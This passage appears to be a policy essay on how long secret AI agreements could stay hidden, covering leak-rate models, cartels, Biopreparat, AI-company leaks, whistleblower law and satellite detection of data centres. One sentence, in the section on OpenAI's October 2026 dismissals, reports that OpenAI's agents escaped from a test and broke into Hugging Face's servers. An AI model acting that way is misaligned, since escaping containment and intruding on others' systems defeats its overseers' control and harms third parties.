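Grimes had no list of who knew about each scandal, so he used the size of the institution. For PRISM, he used the entire NSA staff of 30,000. The science writer Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, objects that this includes even the janitors, when the real number might have been hundreds or even tens. Grimes knew the figure was too high and chose it because a large N makes p small. That is fair when arguing against a moon hoax, but it gives a poor best guess for anyone planning a real secret. If 300 people knew about PRISM, the same six years imply a p of about 1 in 2,400, a hundred times higher than with 30,000. The FBI figure has the same weakness, because the 500 people are the modern forensic staff and only 28 agents did the hair analysis at the centre of the scandal. With N = 28, p would be about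 1 in 230.

These three secrets, like the known secret treaties, all became public, which also biases the estimate in the other direction. Grimes acknowledges this but expects the inflated staff numbers to outweigh it.

Even with an accurate N, a single exposure date is weak evidence about the rate of leaks. If a secret comes out after six years, the average wait for a secret of that kind could be anywhere from about 20 months to more than 230 years, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Grimes assumes that the chance of exposure had reached one half by the time the scandal broke. That is only a convention, and some secrets come out early through bad luck, so his values aren't the strict lower bounds he presents them as.

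The philosopher Hagen (2022) gives the fullest critique in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*. The Tuskegee study ran for 40 years, but Grimes counts only the 25 after penicillin became a known cure, because he says the study was not unethical before then. Hagen rejects that moral judgement and adds that it is irrelevant to how long people can keep a secret. He also thinks the case refutes Grimes outright, since thousands of people who keep a secret for 40 years are a precedent for others. But one such case does not refute Grimes, because at his own p, a secret with 6,700 insiders has about a one in three chance of lasting that long. Hagen also gives a better reason to distrust the Tuskegee figure, which is that the researchers deceived the patients but published their results in medical journals all along.

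Hagen's most important objection is to the assumption that any leak is enough to expose a secret. In 2006 Mark Klein, a technician at AT&T, said publicly that the telephone company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. Two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also tried to raise the alarm. The surveillance became an acknowledged fact only when Snowden produced documents. Buxtun also raised concerns about Tuskegee several times before anyone acted on them. So p combines the chance that an insider discloses something with the chance that outsiders believe it, and the second depends heavily on evidence. An agreement with no written text may therefore be safer, because an insider who reveals it can't prove much. An insider who can copy a signed text is much more likely to be believed.

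### Price-fixing cartels

Business cartels, whose members secretly agree to fix prices, allow a partly independent check. Governments have prosecuted hundreds of them, which gives far more data than three scandals can. *Price Fixing* (Bryant and Eckard, 1991) estimated from American cases that the federal authorities had at most a 13 to 17 per cent chance of catching a cartel in a given year. *Cartels* (Combe, Monnier and Legal, 2008) applied the same method to the European Union and found a chance of about 13 per cent. *Probability of cartel detection in Spain* (García-Verdugo, Merino and Martín, 2019) found 10.7 per cent for Spain.

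These studies infer the rate from how long the discovered cartels had lasted. But a cartel can also end because its members fall out or the market changes. Harrington and Wei show in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us* that durations alone can't separate detection from collapse. If 15 per cent of cartels end each year, the authorities might be catching 15 per cent while none collapse, or catching 2 per cent while 13 per cent collapse. The published figures are therefore upper limits on the detection rate, though many later studies have treated them as the rate itself.

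More encouragingly, the same paper shows that if every cartel faces the same yearly chances of collapse and discovery, the discovered ones are a representative sample, and their average duration equals the average for all cartels. When cartels differ from one another, the sample becomes biased, but Harrington and Wei found the bias to be modest. According to García-Verdugo and colleagues, it is at most a 10 per cent overestimate or a 15 per cent underestimate. Secret treaties probably differ from one another more than price-fixing deals do, so the bias could be larger for them.

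The cartel figures can be roughly compared with Grimes's by guessing that about 20 executives know about a typical cartel. If the authorities caught 15 per cent of cartels a year, the equivalent p would be about 0.8 per cent per person, some 2,000 times the PRISM value. If they caught only 1.5 per cent and the rest collapsed, p would still be three times the FBI value. Part of the difference arises because cartels' victims notice high prices and complain, which isn't a leak by an insider. Still, Grimes's lowest value seems far too low for private companies. The comparison is most relevant to agreements between AI developers, which competition authorities might pursue as cartels.

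Since the 1990s many authorities have also tried to raise the rate through leniency programmes, which waive or reduce punishment for the first member to confess. These programmes break the assumption that insiders act independently, because an executive who suspects that a rival is about to confess has a reason to confess first. One person's nervousness can therefore make all the others more likely to confess.

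The evidence that leniency works is mixed. *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Miller, 2009) examined 20 years of American cases and found a pattern consistent with both better detection and stronger deterrence. But *Price-Fixing Hits Home* (Levenstein and Suslow) studied more than 500 cartels that the Justice Department prosecuted between 1961 and 2013, and found that a stronger amnesty policy had no significant effect on when they broke up. Both could be right, because they measure different things. Leniency might help prosecutors convict cartels that were ending anyway. Perhaps 80 to 90 per cent of American leniency applications came after the Justice Department had opened an investigation, which suggests that rewards for confessing work best on people who already fear being caught.

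### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union kept a much larger secret than any cartel has. In 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and producing biological weapons. Soon afterwards it set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian pharmaceutical organisation that developed them on an industrial scale. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, said it had about 30,000 staff. The West had no senior insider's account until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. The British and American governments then raised the matter privately with the Soviet government, and the public learned little before 1992.

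This case tests whether a large staff can keep a secret, although the secret was a violation of a public treaty, not a secret agreement. If all 30,000 people knew what they were working on, we would expect more than 100 exposing leaks between 1973 and 1989 using the FBI value of p. Even using the PRISM value, we would expect about two, and the chance of none would be only one in seven. So p must have been very low, or far fewer people knew. Many employees probably saw only their own part of the work and were given a cover story about vaccines or defence. If 1,000 people understood the whole, 16 years of silence is easily consistent with the PRISM value, but would still have only about a 2 per cent chance under the FBI value.

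The Soviet political system explains much of this. A scientist who wanted to talk had no free press to go to, could rarely travel, and risked a charge of treason. Staff loyalty was only part of the reason p was low, so a government in a different political system can't assume the same p. The secrecy was also incomplete. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, part of the wider weapons programme, and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet authorities blamed tainted meat, but by the following year the US government had publicly voiced its suspicions.

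When an open state and a closed one make an agreement, the total leak rate is the sum of the two states' rates. Suppose each side has 500 insiders, and those in the open state leak at the FBI rate while those in the closed state leak at a hundredth of it. The chance of exposure within five years is 46 per cent, and almost all of that risk comes from the open state. Cutting the closed state's list of insiders to ten would barely change the risk, so its government might reasonably insist that the open state cut its list instead.

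### Is the half-life of secrets shrinking?

These figures all come from the past, and p may have risen since. Peter Swire, a privacy scholar who served on the panel that reviewed American surveillance after Snowden, argued in 2015 that secrets have become much harder to keep. He writes in Just Security's *The Declining Half-Life of Secrets* that intelligence agencies might once have kept a secret for 25 years or more, but that many secrets now come out much sooner. A half-life is the time it takes for half of a group of secrets to come out. If the leak rate is constant, the half-life equals 0.69 divided by λ, so if it fell from 25 years to five, λ would have risen from about 0.03 a year to 0.14.

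Swire gives three reasons. The first is computing. Daniel Ellsberg struggled to get the Pentagon Papers into print in 1971, but a leaker can now post files online without a newspaper, and amateurs can combine scraps of data to track spy satellites. Second, agencies now depend on contractors and technologists who may feel little loyalty to them. None of the many intelligence officials Swire spoke to about Snowden called him a whistleblower, meaning an insider who discloses what he believes to be wrongdoing. A leader at a large Silicon Valley company guessed that more than 90 per cent of its employees would call him one. Third, agencies used to listen passively from outside the Soviet Union, but they now break into systems whose owners may detect them, and they work with many young companies that have no history of keeping government secrets.

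These are good reasons to expect more leaks, and the one about the workforce applies especially strongly to AI companies, but Swire doesn't measure the change. The figure of 25 years comes from the American rule on when agencies must normally declassify documents, and he doesn't show that secrets used to last that long. He gives examples of secrets that came out but doesn't count those that didn't. His leading example, the 2015 theft of personnel records on 22 million people from the Office of Personnel Management, was a hack of a database whose existence wasn't secret. Several of his mechanisms also work through outsiders, so they could shorten the life of a secret even if every insider were as discreet as before. In that case, λ would rise without any increase in p.

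To test the claim, someone would have to choose a set of secrets as they began and follow all of them, including those that never came out. An official with the right clearances could do this for secret US agreements. Deeks estimates that there are a dozen binding ones a year, or about 120 per decade. With a half-life of 25 years, about 15 of those 120 would be public five years after signature. With a half-life of five years, 60 would be public, and that difference is far too large to be chance. The official would have to count a secret as public at the same level of exposure each time, and record how each one came out and how many people knew it. If agreements signed in the 2010s came out twice as fast as those of the 1990s but had twice as many insiders, p would be unchanged, and governments could restore the old half-life by telling fewer people.

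## Disclosure by insiders

Governments can reduce the number of insiders only so far. Besides the people who negotiate an agreement, carry it out or check compliance, press officers might need to know about it so that they don't deny too much. People who are told later had no say in the decision to keep the agreement secret, and some may object to it.

### Why people disclose secrets

Ellsberg and Snowden acted on conscience, but most leaks have more ordinary causes. *The Leaky Leviathan* (Pozen, 2013), a study of leaks from the US government, uses a list of motives by the political scientist Stephen Hess. Officials leak to feel important, win a reporter's goodwill, help or hurt a policy, settle a grudge, test public reaction to an idea, or reveal an abuse. Hess guessed that vanity was the most common motive, while former officials and academics give more weight to policy fights. Pozen adds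 that some leaks are accidental.

A secret AI agreement would probably provoke policy fights. An official who thinks a cap on training gives away an American lead could try to block the cap by leaking it to a newspaper, and one who thinks the cap is too weak could leak it in the hope of getting a stricter one.

Pozen reports that senior officials leak far more often than junior ones. They meet reporters regularly and have more to gain from leaking. In a Harvard survey from the mid-1980s, 42 per cent of the current and former senior officials who replied said they had felt it appropriate to leak to the press at least once. Only half of those asked replied, and the survey had no question about classified information. If a typical respondent had spent ten years in senior posts, which is a guess, about 5 per cent would have leaked for the first time each year. The chance that an official leaks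 one particular secret must be much lower, since each of them knows many. But an international agreement has to involve these officials, so planners shouldn't assume that they are less likely to leak than the average employee.

### How a secret reaches the public

Insiders often talk to colleagues before they talk to the press. In September 2017 Google began work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. The Pentagon had discussed the programme openly, but Google's part in it was not public. In late February 2018 details of Google's role appeared on an internal mailing list, and the news site Gizmodo published the story on 6 March. More than 3,000 employees then signed a letter of protest. At the end of May newspapers obtained emails in which Google staff had discussed how to keep the AI work out of the publicity. On 1 June Google told employees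 that it would not renew the contract.

The original group had kept the secret for about six months, but it leaked about a week after it reached people nobody had chosen for their discretion. The leak rate (λ) can therefore jump, and a planner who assumes a steady rate would miss this.

A reporter who hears of a secret agreement has to confirm that it exists. Without documents, that usually means finding a second person who learned of it independently, checking names and dates, and asking the parties for comment. A party may confirm it, as Google did when Gizmodo asked about its Maven work. Reporters piece together some stories that look like leaks from several people who each revealed only a little.

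Documents make denial much harder. On 17 May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI required departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, or lose equity they had already earned. They were not allowed to say that the promise existed. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said he had not known about the threat to their equity. Five days later Vox reported on company papers from April 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take equity back. OpenAI then released former employees from the terms.

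Newspapers don't always publish a secret as soon as they confirm it. Pozen notes that they have often delayed stories or left out details after officials warned of harm to national security. The *New York Times* held back its report on the NSA's warrantless wiretapping for about a year before printing it in December 2005. A government that learns of a reporter's enquiries may therefore delay publication, but it can't count on doing so, especially if several outlets have the story.

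### Five disclosures about AI

The table compares Maven and the OpenAI terms with three other cases. Only some of them are secret agreements in the strict sense, because Dragonfly was a company project and the Paris statement was a draft that governments intended to publish.

| Case | Start | Exposure | Time | What came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's part in Project Maven | September 2017 | March 2018 | About 6 months | Existence and gist, later some internal emails |
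| Google's Project Dragonfly | Spring 2017 | August 2018 | About 16 months | Existence and gist |
| OpenAI's exit terms | April 2023 or earlier | May 2024 | At least 13 months | Existence and gist, then text within days |
| Secret terms of the Nimbus contract | 2021 | October 2025 | About 4½ years | Gist and parts of the text (the contract itself was public) |
| Paris AI summit statement | Draft of 30 January 2025 | Early February 2025 | About a week | Full text of the draft |

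Dragonfly was Google's plan for a censored search engine in China. The Intercept, an investigative news site, revealed it with help from a source who had moral objections and said that only a few hundred of Google's 88,000 staff knew about it. If 300 people knew, Grimes's method gives each of them about a 1 in 600 chance per year (p) of exposing it, seven times the highest value Grimes found in his three scandals. Google's leaders discussed the project at a staff meeting two weeks later, and employees relayed the remarks to a *New York Times* reporter during the meeting. A Google executive told a Senate committee in July 2019 that the company had ended the project.

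Nimbus is a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing and AI services to the Israeli government. The contract was public knowledge, and Google employees protested against it for years. In October 2025 the *Guardian*, working with two Israeli outlets, used leaked Israeli finance ministry documents to report a secret clause in it. If a foreign court ordered a company to hand over Israeli data and forbade it to tell Israel, the company was to send Israel a payment whose amount indicated the foreign country's telephone code. A payment of 1,000 shekels would indicate the United States (+1), and 3,900 would indicate Italy (+39). Both companies denied evading their legal obligations.

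This clause stayed hidden much longer than Maven or Dragonfly, even though many Google employees were looking for reasons to object to the contract. Perhaps this is because a few lawyers and finance officials can handle a payment clause, while a search engine needs hundreds of engineers. If so, a secret side letter to a public AI agreement would probably be easier to hide than a secret project, though this is conjecture from one case.

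The Paris draft had much weaker protection. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, got the statement from multiple sources and printed it in full in *Leaked*, the week before the summit of 10 and 11 February 2025. Nobody had much reason to guard the text, because dozens of governments had to consider it and a version was going to be published anyway. Critics used the leak to call the draft empty and to predict that the United States would not sign, and in the end neither the United States nor Britain signed.

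In the Maven, Dragonfly and OpenAI cases, the people who spoke up appear to have objected to what they revealed. But all five cases became public, so they can't show how often AI companies keep such things secret.

### Why governments tolerate leaks

The US government punishes very few leakers. The Senate Intelligence Committee counted 147 disclosures of classified information in eight newspapers in the first half of 1986. Yet in 2013 Pozen found only about a dozen prosecutions for leaks to the media in the 96 years since Congress had passed the Espionage Act, the main law against leaks. Even among leaks that officials had documented or referred to the Justice Department, fewer than 0.3 per cent had led to an indictment. Dismissal seems to have been rare too. Auditors who reviewed 68 leak investigations carried out by the Defense Department between 1975 and 1982 found no sign that anyone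 had lost a position of trust.

Pozen thinks the government rarely punishes leakers partly because it benefits from leaks, and not only because leakers are hard to catch and a trial might reveal more secrets. Presidents and their advisers often plant stories anonymously. If the government punished every unauthorised leak, readers would know that any remaining anonymous story came from the president's own people and would discount it. Unauthorised leaks also let officials learn what other departments are doing, and they reassure Congress and the press that the executive can't hide everything.

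Many disclosures fall between a leak and a plant, and Pozen calls these "pleaks". An official may sense, without having asked, that the boss would like a story to appear. Reporters have learned parts of the White House framework from unnamed sources, for instance, and outsiders can't tell whether those sources had permission.

The political scientist Rahul Sagar (2013) disagrees in a reply to Pozen. He argues that the executive has been unable as well as unwilling to stop leaks. He thinks that people underestimate the legal and technological obstacles, and that strong public feeling also restrains elected leaders.

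If Pozen is right, a government that wanted to could keep a secret AI agreement much better than it usually keeps secrets. There is some evidence for this. In the 2000s a special prosecutor, free of the Justice Department's usual limits on summoning journalists, pursued the leak of a CIA officer's identity so hard that one reporter spent 85 days in jail. The government also brought more leak prosecutions under Obama than under all earlier presidents combined, according to a brief from the American Constitution Society (2017), a progressive legal group. But Snowden disclosed his files in the middle of that campaign. Governments can probably deter many ordinary leakers when they choose to, but not someone who expects to go to prison or into exile.

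It is also harder for a government to keep tolerating leaks when it has a foreign partner. If an American official hints at a deal with China to win an argument in Washington, Chinese leaders have to decide whether the president approved the hint, and they may well assume he did.

### What the law protects

Whistleblower laws give little help to someone who exposes a classified agreement, and Pozen describes the federal statutes as marginal in national security matters. They let officials report abuses to certain colleagues and congressional committees, but never to the press. They also do not guarantee that a whistleblower keeps a security clearance, and losing the clearance usually means losing the job. Leakers also risk up to ten years in prison under the Espionage Act.

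Company employees mostly face civil penalties, such as a lawsuit for breaking a non-disclosure agreement, along with dismissal and the loss of equity. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity when he refused to sign the exit terms in 2024. That June, he and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. If a government classified an AI agreement and gave the company's insiders security clearances, they would also face the criminal penalties.

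California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, is the first American law to protect whistleblowers at frontier AI developers. It forbids developers to punish certain employees for reporting catastrophic dangers, and requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. The danger must threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The final text covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so it would probably not cover a lawyer or press officer who knew of a secret agreement.

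The European Commission opened an online channel for reports about breaches of the AI Act in November 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report them. The directive can also protect someone who goes to the press, if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger to the public is imminent. But it does not affect national rules on classified information, and the AI Act does not apply to systems built only for military or national security purposes.

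US Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Neither version had become law by the start of December 2026. The outlook for AI legislation in general was poor that autumn. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

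All these laws protect people who report danger or wrongdoing, and a secret promise to train smaller models is neither. An employee who revealed that a company was breaking the promise might be protected, but one who revealed only that the promise existed probably would not. If an agreement between companies amounted to a criminal cartel, however, a 2020 federal law would protect an employee who reported it to the authorities. The laws also mostly protect reports made to the government, which are of little use when the government is a party to the secret.

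### OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026

Legal protection may matter less to employees than what they see happen to their colleagues. On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety teams, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI had invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to examine the incident, and Korbak was its technical contact.

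OpenAI says an investigation found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." OpenAI told NPR that each of the three researchers had broken the rules more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with outside evaluators (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). It also shared an internal memo in which a research leader agreed with their safety recommendations and wrote that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns.

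The researchers call these reasons pretexts. Korbak says that communicating with METR was his job, and that a manager told him, with nothing in writing, that the problem was how he had done it. Balesni says that OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups, but that he never shared the company's intellectual property. Wang says the company's reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She says she had received access for recruiting work and had asked the IT department to remove it. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) describes a joint letter in which the three also denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to The Information, a technology news site.

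Outsiders can't yet judge who is right. OpenAI has not published the specific violations, perhaps for legal reasons or to protect the information itself, and the researchers can't prove a motive. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company may enforce a real rule more strictly against people it finds troublesome. A similar dispute arose in 2024, when Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that OpenAI had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov. Aschenbrenner later said that his supposed leak was a safety document he had shared with three outside researchers for comment, after removing what he thought was sensitive.

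The dismissals have the same effect on other employees whoever is right. If employees can't tell which conversations are safe, cautious ones will say less to anybody outside, including auditors the company has invited. But the dismissals also led to a public letter and weeks of press coverage. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers. Dismissals may therefore discourage current employees from talking but give former employees a reason to talk. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

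### Would AI staff expose an agreement they support?

AI employees seem more likely than officials to disclose a secret they object to. They rarely risk prison and can often find another job quickly. Swire's conversations in Silicon Valley suggested that many of them also feel more loyalty to their field than to an employer or a government. They are used to arguing in public, too. In September 2026, a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a warning about existential risk, and the resignation went viral. The comparison with officials is conjecture, because no one has data on how many secrets each group keeps. Officials also leak a great deal, and AI employees' wealth in company shares gives them a strong reason to stay quiet until they can sell.

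Insiders might be less likely to expose a secret safety agreement, because many of them would welcome it. NPR reports that more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter in July 2026 calling for a slowdown in frontier development. If Washington and Beijing secretly agreed to a slowdown, these employees would have little reason to sabotage it, and they might keep quiet if they believed that exposure would destroy it. In none of the AI cases above is an insider known to have exposed an arrangement they supported.

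But someone who wants a slowdown may still object to keeping it secret. They may think that the public has a right to know about it, or that a public promise would be harder to abandon. The 2024 letter was a complaint about confidentiality. Supporters can also turn into whistleblowers if they come to believe that the other side or their own company is cheating. People can also reveal an agreement out of vanity or carelessness, whether or not they disapprove of it, and an engineer who is proud of it may be more tempted to mention it to a friend.

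A minority of opponents could also be enough to expose an agreement. Suppose 2,000 people know about it, and 95 per cent of them support it and leak at the lowest rate that Grimes found. If the other 100 leak at the rate estimated for Dragonfly, the chance of exposure within five years is about 58 per cent, and nearly all of the risk comes from them. With only 20 opponents, the chance falls to about 19 per cent. These numbers are only illustrative, but they suggest that how many insiders strongly object matters more than whether most approve. The parties can't easily find out how many object in advance, because they would have to tell people about the agreement to ask their opinion of it.

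## Satellite images, chip sales and other open evidence

Outsiders can uncover some secrets even when every insider keeps quiet. Anyone can look at building permits and job adverts, or buy satellite images and trade records, and piece together what they show. This is called open-source intelligence (OSINT). Telling fewer people about an agreement lowers the leak rate (λ), but this risk remains because outsiders can still see a data centre.

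### From a permit to a chip count

Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, keeps a public catalogue of AI data centres that includes the site OpenAI uses at Abilene, Texas. Nobody tried to hide the site, so there are several ways to check the result. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for data centres describes the steps.

Researchers looking for data centres start with documents. Companies that build data centres in the United States normally need an air-quality permit, because their backup diesel generators pollute. The application often gives the address, the owner, the number of buildings and the size of each generator. At Abilene the developer, Crusoe, had also published figures for power and chips in its 2024 impact report. Researchers then check satellite images of the site. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellite are coarse but frequent, and they show when builders cleared the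 land and put on the roofs. Sharper images, in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less, cost money and show the equipment outside. A row of generators, an electrical substation and a lot of cooling equipment together distinguish a data centre from a warehouse.

Cooling is the most useful clue, since nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat. The Abilene images show rows of rectangular units with 24 fans each, which the researchers identified as air-cooled chillers. They use the number and size of the fans to estimate how much heat a unit can remove, with a statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. For a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, with seven cooling towers that have two 5.5-metre fans each, the model gave a capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW), very close to the roughly 212 MW implied by the water flow stated in a permit.

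For Abilene, Epoch AI compared six estimates of total power, which ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and settled on 147 MW. Cooling and other overheads take up part of this, leaving about 103 MW for the computing equipment in each of the eight buildings. An Nvidia GB200 chip draws about 1.2 kilowatts, which Epoch AI multiplies by 1.74 to allow for the rest of the server and the network. If all the chips are of this type, each building can run about 49,000 of them, and the whole site about 395,000. Analysts usually convert chip counts into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a 2022 model) that could do the same work. One GB200 counts as about 2.5 H100s, so Abilene comes to roughly a million, and Epoch AI's *Data centers* gives 1,019,000.

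Most estimates are rougher than this. Epoch AI expects about 80 per cent of its power figures to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Its researchers once estimated the power of a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin at 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size, because they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, though each can house tens of thousands of chips.

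Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is a harder case. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates its construction building by building, starting when workers cleared the land in October 2023. The researchers concluded that one building was running by June 2025 because some of its fans had left coloured streaks in the images. A satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment, so moving blades appear as streaks. In March 2026 they saw water vapour above that building's cooling towers but none above another building, which still had a crane over it. By August three buildings were running, with computing capacity equivalent to about 81,000 H100 chips. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, put this at roughly 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the American site with the most compute. The researchers also relied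 on Huawei's own documents and a local government announcement.

Images can also show that a company's public statements are wrong. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists, compares such statements with images. In April 2025 the developer of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structure was complete, but an image from that month shows unfinished foundations. Also in April, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis, which had permits for 15. After public complaints, the company began to remove the extra turbines.

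### How much outsiders can find

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI located facilities holding 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, apparently counted in H100-equivalents. That share is now well out of date. It dates from November 2025, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, and on 3 December 2026 Epoch AI put its coverage at 46 per cent of global AI compute. The 90 per cent confidence interval is 30 to 79 per cent, so the catalogue could be missing between 21 and 70 per cent.

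Most of the missing sites are probably ordinary, because Epoch AI looks for the biggest data centres first and hasn't yet covered many smaller ones that nobody is hiding. But an undeclared site would be easy to overlook among them. Outsiders also know less about China. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) mapped more than 1,000 Chinese data centres for the research firm SemiAnalysis. They note in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* that published estimates of the country's capacity differ by a factor of 15.

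Researchers can also start with the chips and work out who bought them. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million to a named company. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip ownership, Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI divides that half among the big cloud companies using analysts' estimates, then checks the result against each company's spending on equipment. Of the remaining 4.5 million chips, about 1.1 million belong to Chinese companies and 3.4 million to other owners, some of them unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, which sets a rough upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster.

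I would be a mistake to lean heavily on that ceiling.

 

Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in April 2026 researchers corrected a bookkeeping mistake about Oracle's chips that had inflated the total by around a million H100-equivalents, as much as the entire amount unaccounted for. They added estimates of chips smuggled into China only later that month. The ownership figures also don't show who uses the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips as belonging to the cloud company. An agreement that bound only one AI developer might therefore not affect the ownership figures.

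### Small sites and hidden sites

Koopmanschap and Barten put the lower limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100-class chips. Below that size, the cooling equipment does not look unusual.

| H100-class chips | Power | Cooling visible from above | Chance of recognising the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Good, if nobody is hiding it |
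| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels | Poor |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units; the whole site fits in a 12-metre container | Almost none |

A building of 2,000 square metres can hold 10,000 chips. A cooling tower on a building that small stands out, because only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have one. But there are more candidates to check when the sites are smaller. The world has perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW.

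The 10 MW limit comes from a single test of an automatic classifier, which recognised every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Four is a small sample, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better.

Enforcing a cap on compute involves checking declared data centres, tracking new chips as they leave the factory, and finding chips that are already hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that finding hidden chips fails first as the compute needed for a violation shrinks. Inspectors at a declared site can watch each chip however low the cap is. New chips are also fairly easy to track, because one company, TSMC, makes almost all the advanced ones and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need. But searchers have to pick a hidden site out from ordinary buildings, and under a lower cap a violation can fit in a smaller site,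 which leaves more buildings to check.

Whether 10,000 chips are enough to break an agreement depends on its cap on training compute. Running at 40 per cent of their peak speed, 10,000 H100s perform about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. Four published proposals would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The chips would reach the lowest limit in three days and the highest in about eight years. But better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability, so the parties would have to lower the cap over time. Newer chips also fit more compute into the same building. Scher and Thiergart estimate that performance per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, a 10 MW site would hold ten times as much compute after five years.

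Deliberate concealment makes all this harder. Koopmanschap and Barten think that outsiders can't rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the largest would be difficult to hide. A state could build underground or, as Baker and colleagues mention, under water. Methods that detect underground construction may not distinguish a data centre from any other tunnel. A hidden site with 100,000 H100s would also need about 130 MW of electricity, but Scher and Thiergart point out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce that much without a grid connection.

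Access to images isn't guaranteed either. Scientific American's *War is getting harder to hide from space* reports that the satellite company Planet delayed its images of parts of the Middle East by 14 days during the war with Iran. Other companies and countries have satellites, so a delay like this can at most postpone discovery.

### Natanz, the missile silos and Dimona

Governments have been hiding nuclear sites for much longer than data centres, and outsiders have found some and missed others. In August 2002 an Iranian exile group announced that Iran was building a secret nuclear facility near the town of Natanz. That December the Institute for Science and International Security, a small research group in Washington, published commercial satellite images of the site and concluded that it was probably a uranium enrichment plant. International inspectors saw centrifuges there in February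 2003. The images were very useful, but only after somebody had said where to look. The exiles may have learned of the site from insiders or from a foreign intelligence service.

Researchers found China's new missile silos in 2021 with no known tip from an insider. Decker Eveleth searched commercial satellite images of the desert for inflatable domes like those China had put over silos it was building elsewhere. He and Jeffrey Lewis, of the Middlebury Institute in California, identified about 120 silos under construction near Yumen, and the *Washington Post* published the finding on 30 June. Within a month the Federation of American Scientists reported a second field near Hami. The domes hid the work inside them but made the sites much easier to recognise. The images couldn't show how many of the silos would hold missiles.

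The Eisenhower administration discovered Israel's reactor at Dimona only in the last months of 1960, according to the historians Avner Cohen and William Burr, quoted in the Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery*. By then construction had been under way for at least two years, and more than three years had passed since Israel signed a secret nuclear agreement with France. Cohen and Burr think that if Washington had discovered the site even a year sooner, it might have pressed France and Norway, the foreign suppliers, to end the project. There were no commercial satellites in 1960, and a construction site of that size would probably attract attention sooner today.

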